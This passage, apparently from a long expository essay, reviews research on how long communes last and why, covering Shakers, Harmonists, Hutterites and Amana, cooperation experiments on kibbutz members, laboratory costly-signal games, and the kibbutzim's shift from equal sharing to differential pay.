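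The Harmonists declined much earlier in their history. They reached about a thousand members in 1817, and Thies writes that the group then shrank slowly as people grew old and died. In 1832 perhaps a third of them left with a newcomer who called himself Count de Leon, partly because they were unhappy with celibacy. Fewer than 300 remained when Rapp died in 1847. The Society lasted until 1905, increasingly as a rich estate with a few elderly owners.

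The table applies Brumann's rule to these two movements and to two that allowed marriage. Each count starts in the year the group adopted common property or, for the Hutterites, resumed it.

| Movement | Marriage | Common property | Fell below a third of peak | Full duration | Active duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakers | Forbidden | 1787 to the present | About 1890 | Nearly 240 years | About 100 years |
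| Hutterites | Monogamy | 1859 to the present | Not so far | 167 years | 167 years |
| Harmony | Celibate from 1807 | 1805 to 1905 | By 1847 | 100 years | About 40 years |
| Amana | Allowed, but celibacy ranked higher | Mid-1840s to 1932 | Never | Nearly 90 years | Nearly 90 years |

The Shakers rank first in full duration and Amana ranks last. In active duration, the Hutterites rank above the Shakers, and Amana ranks above Harmony. Amana still had about 1,500 people when it gave up common property, down from a peak of about 1,800.

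### Why celibate communes fade slowly

If everyone died at 80, a celibate commune of 300 people, with five members of every age from 20 to 79, would lose five members a year if it admitted no more recruits and nobody left. It would fall to a third of its size after forty years and disappear after sixty. Brumann's correction removes the last twenty years but keeps the first forty, although the commune stopped renewing itself on the first day. Even active duration therefore somewhat overstates how long celibate communes last.

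The Shakers' decline took even longer than such a calculation would suggest, because they lived so long. According to Coşgel, John Murray found that twenty-year-old Shakers could expect to live at least ten years longer than people of the same age in the other populations he examined. The Shakers also took in some new members as they declined, though their leaders disagreed about whether they should. In 1963 Emma King, the eldress who formally led the Society from the village of Canterbury, New Hampshire, refused to accept any more converts. The community there lasted another twenty-nine years, until its last sister died.

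Communes with families tend to end more abruptly than celibate ones. Parents who lose faith in communal life still have children to provide for, so they have a reason to divide the property while there is plenty of it and they are young enough to use it. Oneida and Amana both did this while most of their members still lived there. A dozen elderly celibates with a large estate have much less reason to break it up, since they have no heirs and the estate will support them. Comparing how long communes lasted in total therefore makes celibacy look more protective than it was, because celibate communes died out slowly while others chose to close.

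The measure has its own weaknesses. The cutoff of one third of peak membership is arbitrary, though the choice makes little difference for the Shakers, who had fallen to half their peak by about 1880. A brief influx also raises the peak and can make an otherwise steady commune seem to have collapsed. Membership also doesn't show how vital a commune is. Theodore Johnson, a convert who joined the Shaker village at Sabbathday Lake, Maine, in 1960, revived much of its religious and everyday life seventy years after the Shakers had ceased to be active by Brumann's definition.

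How long a commune lasted also depends on the starting date chosen. The Hutterites had perhaps 20,000 members in Moravia before the authorities expelled them in 1622, and they later dwindled to a few dozen. If they were treated as one continuous movement from the sixteenth century, their active life would have to end in the seventeenth. Their first place in the table depends on counting the revival of 1859 as a new beginning. This is reasonable, since they had not held property in common for forty years, but researchers have to make that choice case by case.

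### How far forty-three cases can go

Brumann concludes that family and kinship can support a commune as well as weaken it. His evidence weakens the case for abolition more than it proves the opposite. Eight in fifteen is 53 percent, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 27 to 79 percent. Reclassifying one commune would change the figure by seven percentage points. Amana, for example, could be hard to classify because its people married but regarded the unmarried as holier.

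Many of the longest-lived communes came from German-speaking Protestant sects that shared ideas about work, obedience and separation from the world, so they are not independent cases. Celibate communes have nearly always been religious, while secular communes have mostly allowed couples. Simply comparing celibate communes with the rest would therefore attribute some of the benefits of religion to celibacy. It is fairer to compare celibate religious communes with religious communes that allowed marriage, but that leaves even fewer cases.

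The comparison also depends heavily on how researchers count one family-based movement, the Hutterites. Communes with families look overwhelmingly successful if each Hutterite colony counts as a separate commune. Counted together, the Hutterites are a single success that large families, farming skill and limited schooling could all help explain. The logic of Brumann's correction doesn't depend on them, since Harmony would drop below Amana even if the Hutterites had never existed.

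### Thies and a little private property

Thies tested private property alongside other features in a much larger sample, 281 American communes founded between 1683 and 1937. Communes were more likely to succeed if they were pietist sects (which stressed personal devotion and a disciplined life), scored high on an index of practices that induce commitment, allowed some private property or, with some qualification, had anarchic governance. Thies concluded that his results supported the commitment theory, and that communes could also improve their chances by making some concessions to members' self-interest.

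Allowing some private property would plausibly help a commune last, since even a small private income gives the most productive members less reason to leave. But private property could mean a row of cabbages behind a Harmonist house or a whole farm beside the Ephrata cloister, and these left the commune with very different amounts to share. Free riding and brain drain do less damage where members depend less on the common fund, so some of the communes that allowed private property may have lasted because they tried to share less.

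Success could also lead communes to allow private property, rather than the reverse. As modern Hutterite colonies prospered, they let members acquire more possessions, whereas a commune that closes in its second year has little time to relax its rules. An old commune known to have allowed private property may have started doing so only after it had succeeded.

The finding about anarchic governance may partly reflect how these communes treated property. Josiah Warren, an individualist who had lived at New Harmony, founded Modern Times on Long Island in 1851. Its residents had almost no government, but they kept their own houses and exchanged their labour at agreed rates. If many of the communes without a government were like this one, it would be hard to tell whether the lack of government or the private property helped them. Without this explanation, the result is surprising, because Kanter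 and others emphasized obedience to authority.

Later communes offer some support for Thies's combination of commitment and private property. Hugh Gardner scored communes of the 1960s and 1970s on an index that included members' time and money, communion, renunciation and abstinence. According to Thies, Gardner found that the more successful communes required more commitment. Bader and colleagues expected communal sharing to strengthen commitment, so they were surprised that Gardner also found that it shortened the communes' lives.

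In Bader and colleagues' data from the 1990s, 83.1 percent of communes that required income sharing survived for five years, against 84.0 percent of those that did not. After they controlled for other variables, income sharing was associated with about 55 percent lower odds of survival, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Common ownership of land was clearly associated with survival. They suggest that a landlord can sell the site or raise the rent, and that a single member who owns it can ruin everyone by losing interest. Private ownership of the land may therefore harm a commune, while letting members keep their wages may do no harm or even help.

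### Which sacrifices help

These findings are consistent with the evidence that demanding religious communes lasted longer. Thies found that commitment and private property both helped in the same set of communes, and Brumann disputes the value of one particular sacrifice. But their results challenge the practice of adding sacrifices up. Sosis and Bressler's count of costly requirements gives each rule the same weight, although the rules affect a commune in different ways. A ban on children deprives the commune of its next generation, whereas a ban on alcohol takes away a pleasure without reducing the workforce.

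Brumann's correction may also reduce the benefit that Sosis and Bressler attributed to sacrifice. They studied when communes dissolved, so a religious commune in a long, slow decline would still count as durable. Communes that imposed celibacy usually imposed many other rules, so their long declines would make strictness in general look more effective than it was. Repeating the analysis with active duration would show how much of the benefit remains.

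The Hutterites' example suggests that a commune can safely ask members to give up things that would draw them into the outside world or help them leave for it. Most of what Hutterites give up is of this kind, including jewellery, musical instruments, dancing and separate wealth. They keep spouses, children and a family dwelling, which they can enjoy inside the colony. The Shakers gave up private wealth, marriage and family homes, and still had about a century of active life, longer than almost any commune with families. They did so while converts were plentiful, and many of their people, including children they had raised, did not find the life rewarding enough to stay.

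## Experiments on cooperation in communal groups

Historical records show when a commune closed, but not how willing its members were to restrain themselves for one another's benefit. To measure this directly, the anthropologist Richard Sosis and the economist Bradley Ruffle had members of 18 kibbutzim play a game for real money in the first half of 2000. Each player was paired with an unnamed member of the same kibbutz. Sosis and Ruffle published the results in *Religious Ritual and Cooperation* (2003) and, at greater length, in *Does It Pay To Pray?* (2003).

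### An envelope with 100 shekels

The two players have access to one envelope containing 100 shekels, worth about $25 at the time. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, how much to take. If they try to take more than 100 between them, both get nothing. Otherwise each keeps what they took, and the experimenters add half again to whatever is left and split it equally. A player who takes *x* while the other takes *y* therefore receives

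*x* + 0.75(100 − *x* − *y*).

If one player takes 20 shekels and the other takes 60, the remaining 20 grow to 30 and are split equally, so the players end up with 35 and 75. If both take nothing, they get 75 each, and if both take 50, they get 50 each. As long as the envelope isn't empty, taking one more shekel leaves the taker a quarter of a shekel better off and the partner three quarters of a shekel worse off. Kibbutz members faced similar choices every day, because they could use food, electricity and cars freely while the whole kibbutz paid.

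Ruffle and Sosis matched seven religious kibbutzim with eleven secular ones of similar size, age, wealth and degree of sharing. In all, 558 people took part. For each pair of players, one experimenter entered each player's home at the same moment, and the two experimenters exchanged the players' decisions by mobile phone so that neither player learned who the other was. Each player also guessed what the partner would take, and afterwards answered questions that included how often they went to synagogue.

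| Group | Players | Average taken, in shekels | Average guess about partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious men who attended synagogue daily | 68 | 27.2 | 36.1 |
| Religious men who attended less often | 34 | 33.1 | 42.6 |
| Religious women | 108 | 33.7 | 41.0 |
| Secular men | 170 | 30.1 | 39.2 |
| Secular women | 172 | 30.5 | 43.0 |

Religious men as a whole took 29.9 shekels on average, 3.8 fewer than religious women. This difference only just reached statistical significance in a one-sided test. It came entirely from the players who took nothing, 18 men and 4 women. Among the rest, men took about 36 shekels and women about 35.

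Ruffle and Sosis conclude that religious men were the most cooperative of the four groups, taking about 11 shekels less than secular men once they controlled for other characteristics. But the two groups' raw averages differ by only 0.2 shekels. Much of the 11-shekel gap seems to come from how the study set up the comparison. For secular members, it estimated separate effects for eating in the dining hall and working outside the kibbutz, both of which were associated with taking less, so the 11 shekels would apply to a secular man who did neither. Secular men ate about nine meals a week in the dining hall on average, and about a quarter worked outside the kibbutz. Accounting for this shrinks the gap by about 4 shekels on the study's own estimates.

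*Ideology, Religion, and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Sosis and Ruffle, 2004) also reports that members of religious kibbutzim were more cooperative than members of secular ones that still shared. But the raw averages in the earlier paper show religious members cooperating slightly less, taking about 32 shekels compared with 30 for secular members. The evidence is firmer for a difference within the religious kibbutzim, where men who prayed in synagogue every day took about 6 shekels fewer than men who didn't.

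### Prayer, or the people who pray

Orthodox Jewish law requires men to pray three times a day, in a group of at least ten. Women's main rituals are private or take place at home, such as visiting a ritual bath, setting aside a piece of dough when baking and lighting the Sabbath candles. According to the signalling theory, public ritual builds trust. If so, religious men should be more cooperative than religious women, and the men who pray most often should be the most cooperative.

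Ruffle and Sosis could rule out some other explanations. Men and women on secular kibbutzim took almost the same amount, so men are not simply more generous in this game. Religious men and women had nearly the same schooling. Women who went to synagogue at least weekly were no more cooperative than women who went less often, which suggests that prayer matters only where other members expect it. An earlier experiment by John Orbell and colleagues fits this idea. In a largely Mormon town in Utah, Mormon students who attended church more often were more cooperative, but attendance made no difference among other students there or in a part of Oregon where few people went to church.

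This doesn't show that prayer made the men cooperative. Ruffle and Sosis acknowledge that cooperative men may be more likely to attend. A man who skips prayers his community regards as compulsory may also have become unhappy with the kibbutz in general, which would explain both why he misses synagogue and why he takes more money.

Familiarity may also explain the result. Men who meet every day, for whatever reason, may expect one another to be more cooperative, and the men who attended daily prayers did expect their partners to take less. Secular members had no equally frequent gathering apart from meals. They attended about two communal events a month, such as films and lectures, and those who attended more did not take less. Each extra weekly meal in the dining hall was associated with taking about 0.28 shekels less, or less than 3 shekels for ten extra meals. Researchers could separate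 the effects of prayer from those of company and character only by randomly assigning men to pray daily or stay at home, which no religious kibbutz would allow.

*Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action* (Lang, Chvaja and colleagues, 2022) reviews several studies that found similar links in other religions. Montserrat Soler found that members of Candomblé, an Afro-Brazilian religion, contributed more to a common pool if they took part in more ritual. In Mauritius, Dimitris Xygalatas and colleagues found that people who took part more intensely in a painful Hindu festival, or felt more pain, gave more to the temple afterwards. These studies have the same weakness as the kibbutz one, because people choose how much ritual to perform, sometimes to keep a personal vow, calm their anxiety or improve their health.

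### Fellow members and strangers

In *Cooperation and the in-group-out-group bias*, Ruffle and Sosis tested whether communal life makes people more cooperative with everyone or only with those who share it. They paired members of four other kibbutzim either with fellow members or with city residents of similar age, education and standard of living.

City residents took 35.6 shekels on average, and kibbutz members paired with city residents took 35.2. Kibbutz members took less when their partner came from their own kibbutz. In the larger study, where every player's partner came from their own kibbutz, the average was about 31. So kibbutz members cooperated more with one another, but with city residents they were about as cooperative as city residents were.

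Kibbutz members may have expected a city resident to show less restraint, and players in these games generally took more when they expected their partners to. Loyalty could also explain the behaviour. A later field experiment in Jerusalem, *Religious people donate more and are more courteous than secular individuals*, found a related pattern outside the kibbutz. Religious people gave more than secular people, especially when the fundraiser was also religious.

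Ruffle and Sosis attribute kibbutz members' cooperativeness mainly to who joins, rather than to the effects of living there. Players who had spent a larger share of their lives on a kibbutz took more from the envelope. On the religious kibbutzim, someone born there took about 8 shekels more than a new arrival, other things being equal. But lifelong members have both lived on a kibbutz for a long time and never chosen to join one. Either could make them less cooperative, and the measure doesn't separate the two.

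Among religious men who prayed daily, those who had spent more of their lives on a kibbutz did not take more. Ruffle and Sosis suggest that regular collective ritual helps keep a newcomer's enthusiasm from fading. However, they compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through the years when enthusiasm is supposed to fade.

### Groups that destroy their members' money

Researchers can control who has to make a sacrifice in a laboratory, but not in the field. In *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013) tested Iannaccone's claim that useless sacrifices keep out free riders. They recruited 120 students at George Mason University, who had no shared creed and knew nothing about one another.

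Students played in groups of four, and each divided ten tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the group account paid 0.40 experimental dollars to every member, or 1.60 in all. In the ordinary version of the game, a token in the private account paid its owner 1.00. Each student would earn 16 if all four gave everything to the group and 10 if all four kept everything, but any one student earned more by keeping a token than by giving it.

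In the sacrifice version, students could ask for a group that paid less for private tokens, anywhere from 0.95 down to 0.55. The experimenters grouped students with similar requests and set each group's rate at the average of those requests. Nobody received the money lost this way. Lower rates made giving less of a loss, but free riding still paid in every group. A member who gave away a token lost 0.15 in a 0.55 group, compared with 0.55 in a 0.95 group.

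Fifty-one of the 120 students asked for some sacrifice the first time they had the choice. To find out what kind of students these were, Aimone and colleagues asked all the students how much they would give for each average amount the others might give. They classed students who would give nothing, whatever the others gave, as free riders. Of the 60 students who played the ordinary game first, 12 were free riders, and none of them later chose a sacrifice. Another 25 gave more when others gave more, and 14 of them chose one.

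The experimenters also assigned another 40 students to groups at random, to separate the effect of the sacrifice from the effect of who chose it. The table shows the average number of tokens, out of ten, that students gave in the two rounds of the sacrifice game.

| Return on a private token | Chose their group, first round | Assigned at random, first round | Chose their group, second round | Assigned at random, second round |
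|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.55 to 0.65) | 7.0 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| Medium (0.70 to 0.90) | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| High (0.95) | 1.9 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

These figures come from a 2010 manuscript of the study. *Cooperation through unproductive costs* (2013), a later summary by the same researchers, puts the contributions at about 85, 35 and 15 percent of what members had.

Students who chose a large sacrifice gave far more than students who had to accept one, which is good evidence that the sacrifice screened out free riders. The evidence is weaker for Iannaccone's other mechanism, in which closing off private pleasures makes members put more into the group. If this mechanism worked by itself, students assigned at random to the low private return should have given more than those assigned to the high one. They did in the second round but not the first. With only 40 students in ten groups,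 a few unusually generous or selfish players could have produced either result.

The sacrifice took little from committed members because it applied only to the tokens they kept. A student in a 0.60 group who gave seven tokens lost 1.2 on the other three. If everyone in the group did the same, each would earn about 13, compared with about 10.7 for members of a 0.95 group who gave 1.9 tokens each. A ban on trips to town similarly takes little from members who already devote their time to the group, but a fast burdens committed members too.

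### Paying at the door

Lang and colleagues tested a sacrifice that everyone in the group had to make, however much they contributed. They first sorted 372 Czech students by how cooperatively they played one game. About a week later, the students played five rounds of a similar game in groups of four. Beforehand, each chose between a group whose members threw away some of their money before every round, to show that they meant to contribute, and a group that threw away nothing. The researchers randomly set the amount at 15 percent of their money for some students and 2.5 percent for others.

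The larger sacrifice separated cooperators from selfish players more effectively, and those who made it put more of their remaining money into the common pool. But the students who made the small sacrifice earned the most. Lang and colleagues had predicted that players would recoup the larger sacrifice, and they concluded that a group has to weigh the size of a signal against its benefits.

The returns in Aimone's game show why this is difficult. If members burn 15 percent of their ten tokens and contribute the rest, each ends up with 13.6. Members of a group in the ordinary game, where nobody burns tokens, get the same return by contributing six tokens each. Burning 15 percent as a signal is therefore worthwhile only if members would otherwise contribute fewer than six. If burning 2.5 percent produces equally devoted members, each ends up with 15.6.

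More recent work has focused on how people respond to signals. In *Perfect conformity to observable minimal rituals engenders trust* (2025), Tan and Jayasekara report an experiment in which people trusted others more for performing even a trivial ritual perfectly where it could be seen. If a trivial ritual is enough to win trust, the heavy demands of a Hutterite colony or a monastery need further explanation. In *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius* (2025), Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues question whether the standard theory of costly signals, which biologists developed for animals, applies to human cooperation.

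### From one envelope to a lifetime

Players in the kibbutz game gave up little money by being generous. The average player took about 31 shekels and expected the partner to take about 41. A purely selfish player with that expectation would have taken and received 59. By taking 31, the average player could expect to receive 52, giving up 7 shekels (less than $2) and leaving the partner 21 shekels better off. Taking less was also safer, because both players got nothing if one guessed wrong and took too much, so some of the apparent cooperation may have been caution.

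Small stakes suit some of the problems of communal life. Members can waste food or leave the heating on without anyone noticing, and each lapse costs the others only a little. An anonymous game is a reasonable test of how people behave in such cases, but a poor test of how hard they work in the fields, where neighbours watch and gossip and a reputation for idleness lasts for years. A single round also can't show whether people keep cooperating after a disappointment. Even the five rounds that Lang and colleagues ran are few compared with forty years of communal living.

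Ruffle and Sosis suggest that cooperation through ritual helps explain why religious kibbutzim did better economically. They cite research showing that religious kibbutzim produced more per person than secular ones in every decade, and note that the religious kibbutzim did not need the debt relief that secular ones received after the crisis of the 1980s. Their game can't establish this explanation, because they deliberately chose secular kibbutzim that were also doing well. A better test would measure cooperation in many kibbutzim and see which prospered or stopped sharing over the following twenty years.

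The game also included only members who had stayed. Secular members who worked outside the kibbutz and handed over their salaries, which were often high, took about 6 shekels fewer than others. Ruffle and Sosis think these members showed their commitment by staying when they could have left and kept the money. Equally skilled members who had decided to keep their salaries had left before the experiment.

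## How the kibbutzim gave up equal pay

When Ruffle and Sosis did their fieldwork in 2000, some kibbutzim had stopped paying their members equally, and most of the others stopped within a few years. Equal sharing had lasted about ninety years by then, and about 120,000 people still lived by it in 1995. Researchers can follow the end of equal pay much more closely than the last years of Oneida or Amana, because Israeli census-takers, a credit-rating company and a university institute all collected data on the kibbutzim.

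### How the classic kibbutz held together

In 1920 there were 12 kibbutzim, with 805 residents in total. By 1950 there were 214, with about 67,000 residents, and by 1987 there were 268, with 127,000. Members ate free in the dining hall and received free medical care, schooling and support in old age. They also had equal budgets for clothing, furniture and similar goods. At first each category had a separate budget, so nobody could save on clothes and spend the money on a holiday. In the 1970s some kibbutzim began to give each member a single sum to spend freely.

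Abramitzky (2018), in *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, asks why this system thrived for so long, although it gave members strong reasons to free ride or move to the city. One reason is that members chose newcomers carefully. Applicants lived on the kibbutz for a trial period of a year or two before the members voted on them. The trial showed how applicants worked, which a certificate could not, but it did not remove adverse selection. Between 1983 and 1995, city dwellers who moved to a kibbutz had previously earned about 20 percent less than those who stayed in the city, even though kibbutzim turned away applicants with very little education or skill.

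Kibbutz members held their wealth in common and received only a modest sum if they left, which discouraged leaving. Those born on a kibbutz also gave up what would have been their inheritance, because their parents had no savings to pass on. Kibbutzim also limited what members could earn elsewhere. For many years they discouraged young people from taking the Israeli school-leaving certificate. In the 1970s they let members study agronomy, which was useful to a farming village, but not law, which was worth more in Tel Aviv.

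The founders were socialists and Zionists, and kibbutz schools taught children to put the group before themselves. But members also valued security. Abramitzky cites a survey from the late 1960s in which more than a thousand members ranked the aims of the kibbutz. Social security, freedom from economic worry and an adequate standard of living, taken together, came second, after building a just society.

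Social pressure seems to have kept people at work. In the censuses of 1961, 1972, 1983 and 1995, kibbutz members reported longer working weeks than other Jewish Israelis, both urban and rural. Neighbours can easily see whether someone turns up, but not how well they work. Members also limited one another's privacy. Diao (2020), in *Collective Defense by Common Property Arrangements*, describes a ban on private teakettles and quotes a 1962 book on kibbutz life to explain it. Members were supposed to socialise in the dining hall, and according to the book, drinking tea in their own rooms would bring back privacy in everything else.

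### A debt crisis that hit unevenly

Until the 1980s, kibbutzim shared with one another as well as among their own members. They belonged to national federations, known as movements, which recommended how much each kibbutz should spend per member. Each kibbutz was also liable for the others' debts. This insured a kibbutz against a failed factory or a bad harvest, but it also recreated the free-rider problem between kibbutzim, because one that borrowed recklessly could expect the rest to help pay.

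In the early 1980s borrowing looked almost free because inflation was very high and most loans were not linked to prices. If prices tripled while a kibbutz held a loan, the real value of the debt fell by two thirds. Kibbutzim borrowed to build factories, dining halls and swimming pools, and to enlarge members' apartments so that children could sleep at home.

In 1985 the government stopped the inflation with a programme that linked loans to prices and raised interest rates. Debts that treasurers had expected to shrink began to grow. Some kibbutzim had also lost money when the shares of Israel's main banks crashed, or when an investment adviser whom many kibbutzim used went bankrupt. World prices for farm goods also fell.

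The government, the banks and the movements began negotiating in 1989 and set up a board to settle the debts. It ended the mutual guarantee, so each kibbutz had to live on its own resources. By 1994 officials had sorted 204 kibbutzim by how badly the crisis had hurt them. They judged that 31 remained strong, 42 had suffered somewhat but needed no help, 104 were in more trouble but could eventually repay in full, and 27 could not repay without assistance. The settlement wrote off debt that a kibbutz could never repay, but not enough to move it into a stronger category.

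Abramitzky treats these events as a natural experiment, an event that changes the circumstances of some groups and not others almost at random. Before the crisis, all kibbutzim had similar living standards and shared equally. Afterwards their wealth differed widely, and he attributes the differences largely to luck, the timing of loans and treasurers' guesses about government policy.

### From equal shares to wages

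People began leaving before any kibbutz changed its pay rules. In the late 1980s the kibbutzim had a net loss of 2,000 to 3,000 members a year. Those who remained tried smaller changes first. They let more members take jobs outside, hired outside managers, and began charging for meals, electricity and laundry. Some kibbutzim also began to record "shadow wages", an estimate of what each member's work would earn on the open market, which let members see how much income they gave up under equal sharing.

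In 1995 two kibbutzim, Gesher Haziv and Naot Mordechai, became the first to pay differential wages, which depend on a member's job and hours. Diao reports that such a change needed 75 percent of the vote in the general assembly, and that arguments could last for years, with people on both sides threatening to leave.

Most reformed kibbutzim let members keep part of their earnings and pooled the rest. Suppose one member earns 12,000 shekels a month and another earns 4,000. Under equal sharing, each gets 8,000. If each keeps 60 percent and they share the rest equally, the first gets 10,400 and the second 5,600. The lower earner still gets 1,600 more than she earns, and the higher earner has much less reason to leave the kibbutz.

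A classification that Abramitzky used shows how far secular kibbutzim had moved by about 2004.

| Arrangement | How members are paid | Kibbutzim |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | Equal budgets | 39 |
| Differential pay at the margin | Mostly equal, with a small part based on earnings | 29 |
| Sharing with differential pay | A larger part based on earnings | 35 |
| Safety net | A still larger part based on earnings | 110 |
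| Community settlement | Members keep their earnings, less ordinary taxes | 3 |

About forty more kibbutzim were still debating what to do. Even the safety-net kibbutzim took a much larger share of each extra shekel a member earned than the Israeli tax authorities did, so they had moved away from equality but still redistributed income. A public committee that the government formed in 2003 concluded that a kibbutz could choose its own level of sharing as long as it kept some minimum guarantee of mutual support among its members.

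Reform also led kibbutz members to argue about whether they should own their homes. Members who can sell their homes can leave more easily, but a kibbutz that pays its engineers more has less need to make leaving hard.

### Who left

Abramitzky studied whether the most productive members were the most likely to leave. He used a 4 percent sample of Israelis for whom statisticians had linked answers from the 1983 and 1995 censuses. Nearly all kibbutzim shared equally throughout that period. The sample included 1,577 kibbutz members aged 21 to 54 in 1983, and 343 of them, or 22 percent, had left by 1995.

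Members with at least a high-school education were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave than those with less schooling. Members in highly skilled occupations were over 8 points more likely to leave, and those in low-skilled occupations were over 9 points less likely. These differences are large, given that the average exit rate was 22 percent. After moving to the city, leavers earned more than city natives of similar background, which suggests that they were also more productive in ways the census did not record.

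Educated young people leave villages everywhere, so some of this might have happened without equal sharing. But the gap between how often educated and uneducated people left was wider on kibbutzim than in other rural areas. Fewer people left kibbutzim overall, as one would expect if shared wealth discouraged members from leaving.

Wealthier kibbutzim also kept more of their members. The average exit rate was about 6 percent, and each step up a four-step credit rating was associated with a rate 0.57 percentage points lower, after allowing for size, age and other characteristics. The share of members who voted for socialist parties, one of Abramitzky's measures of ideology, made no difference to exit rates. To protect confidentiality, the census sample does not record which kibbutz a person lived in, so researchers could not use it to test the insurance model's most specific prediction, that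 able members would leave poor kibbutzim in greater numbers than rich ones.

### Which kibbutzim stayed equal

Abramitzky then compared 184 secular kibbutzim to see which had kept equal pay. He combined credit ratings, fixed capital and the government's assessment of each kibbutz into a wealth score. He measured ideology by the share of members voting for socialist parties, the decline in that share, and whether the kibbutz belonged to Artzi, the most socialist movement, as about a third did. The table shows how each measure was associated with the chances of keeping full sharing and of ending up in the safety-net group.

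| Difference between kibbutzim | Chance of full sharing | Chance of safety-net pay |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth one standard deviation higher | From 14% to 26% | From 57% to 36% |
| Belonging to Artzi | From 14% to 23% | From 57% to 41% |
| Socialist vote 10 points higher | From 12% to 20% | From 58% to 42% |
| Socialist vote fell by 10 points more | From 12% to 4% | From 58% to 74% |

Abramitzky concludes that wealth mattered more than ideology. Wealth alone accounted for 14 percent of the variation in how equally kibbutzim paid, ideology alone for 6 percent, and the two together for 17 percent. These figures support his ranking but leave more than four fifths of the variation unexplained. The difference between wealth and ideology was also smaller than the percentages suggest. When he analyzed both together, one standard deviation more wealth was associated with a chance of full sharing that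 was 10 percentage points higher, compared with 7 points for ideology.

His measures of ideology are also imprecise. On the average kibbutz, 90 percent of votes went to socialist parties, and most kibbutzim were close to that average, so votes are a poor way to tell which were more committed to socialism. A better measure might have shown that ideology mattered more. The figures for declining socialist votes, however, may overstate ideology's role. They compare the elections of 1984 and 2003, and many kibbutzim had already reformed by 2003. If unequal pay made members less socialist, part of the association between reform and declining socialist votes comes from the effect of pay on votes.

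The natural experiment wasn't perfectly random either. The credit company did not rate kibbutzim before the crisis, so Abramitzky could not check whether the ones that became poor had been like the rest. Treasurers may have taken bigger financial risks where members already took less interest in common affairs, and that loss of interest could have led to both the debts and the end of equal pay. A poor kibbutz also has a simpler reason to reward high earners, which is that it has loans to repay and needs everyone to earn more, whether or not anyone is about to leave. The lower exit rates in wealthy kibbutzim are therefore better evidence for lock-in than the pay rules are.

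Kibbutzim with older members were less likely to keep equal pay, even though pensioners gain from equal sharing. Abramitzky suggests that older members depended on the work of the young and had more to lose if the young left. On this view, they accepted a smaller share to keep the young from leaving, because there would be very little to share without them.

### Students and voters after the reforms

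The reforms changed what young people could gain from studying. Under equal sharing, good exam results could help those who planned to leave but brought no extra income to those who stayed. Abramitzky and the economist Victor Lavy compared kibbutzim that reformed in different years and found that high-school students' grades rose and fewer dropped out once a kibbutz moved away from equal sharing.

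This is useful evidence because the students were not yet earning wages. It suggests that equal pay had weakened their effort in schoolwork, which gossip in the dining hall could not easily keep in check. Even so, kibbutz members had on average more years of schooling than other Israelis of similar origin, mainly because almost everyone finished high school, although they were somewhat less likely to hold a degree.

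*The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior* (Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2022) examined whether unequal pay also changed what members believed. An institute at the University of Haifa had surveyed kibbutz members every year for 25 years. The study used about 14,600 of the responses, from 240 kibbutzim between 1993 and 2011, and compared members whose kibbutz had reformed with members of similar kibbutzim that reformed earlier or later.

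After a reform, members came to favour unequal wages, extra pay for overtime and competition in the labour market more, and joint ownership of the means of production less. They also became more supportive of a safety net for weaker members, and the reform had no effect on their belief in the Marxist principle that people should contribute what they can and receive what they need. Older and less educated members also came to favour the market more, although they had the most to lose from it in relative terms.

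Abramitzky and colleagues attribute the change mainly to rising living standards and better work habits, both of which members reported after the reforms. Before the reforms, one member had called his kibbutz a "paradise for parasites". Even a low earner could gain if the total to be shared grew enough, and older members may also have been relieved that their children were staying. Support for a safety net also grew. Nobody had needed a separate promise to look after the weak under equal sharing, but once wages differed, that promise was what remained of the old system, and members had a reason to defend it.

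The researchers also looked at votes in national elections. They compared kibbutzim that reformed in the year before an election with those that reformed in the year after, assuming the timing was a matter of chance. They also compared kibbutzim that reformed in 1997 and 1998 with those that waited until 2000 or 2001. In both comparisons, reform moved votes from the left to the centre and right. The shift came from the less socialist kibbutzim, while those in the more ideological movement did not change how they voted. Israelis also vote on relations with the Palestinians, but early and late reformers faced that issue at the same elections.

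Members' attitudes started to change about two years before their kibbutz reformed, roughly when they began to debate the reform. Three quarters of voters had to agree, so changing opinions must have helped bring it about. But opinions shifted significantly again after the new pay rules took effect, so the way members were paid seems to have partly shaped their beliefs. This makes it harder to explain the end of equal pay by an earlier loss of faith.

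### Rival explanations

The debt crisis best explains why some kibbutzim reformed and others did not, but on its own it poorly explains why equal pay ended when it did. The founders had been much poorer than their grandchildren and had shared everything, and the first differential wages came ten years after the shock of 1985. In the insurance model, equal pay depends on how a kibbutz's wealth compares with the extra pay that able members could get elsewhere, so poverty is less of a threat when everyone outside is poor too.

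A boom in high technology during the 1990s raised the pay of skilled workers in Israeli cities, just as indebted kibbutzim had less to offer them. The timing fits the move away from equal pay. But Israel is small, and Abramitzky argues that the boom affected all kibbutzim similarly and so cannot explain the differences between them. Kibbutz membership tended to shrink when the economy grew, but the correlation from 1966 to 2000 was weak (−0.22), with growth accounting for about 5 percent of the variation.

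The loss of state support is another partial explanation. The historian Henry Near argued that without Zionist institutions and the Israeli state, the kibbutzim might have been no more than a handful of eccentric communities. In return for help, they settled land, absorbed immigrants and guarded the borders. In 1977 their old ally, the Labor party, lost power to Likud, which had no such attachment to them. Yet the next few years were probably the most prosperous in kibbutz history, thanks to cheap credit. The loss of support hurt most later, when indebted kibbutzim could no longer count on a friendly government to rescue them on generous terms.

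Sociologists have favoured fading ideology as the explanation. Surveys found each generation of members less committed than the one before, and for people born on a kibbutz, staying was the default. Socialism was also losing its appeal worldwide by the late 1980s. These changes made equal pay easier to abandon, but they were too gradual to explain why so many kibbutzim changed within about a decade.

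Diao objects that such accounts are rarely testable. If a researcher infers from members' sharing that they were idealistic, idealism cannot then explain the sharing. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since equal sharing attracts cooperative people and may make members more cooperative. Diao points to the games in which kibbutz members were no more generous to city residents than city residents were. That evidence is weaker than Diao suggests, because a socialist can be devoted to one community without being generous to strangers.

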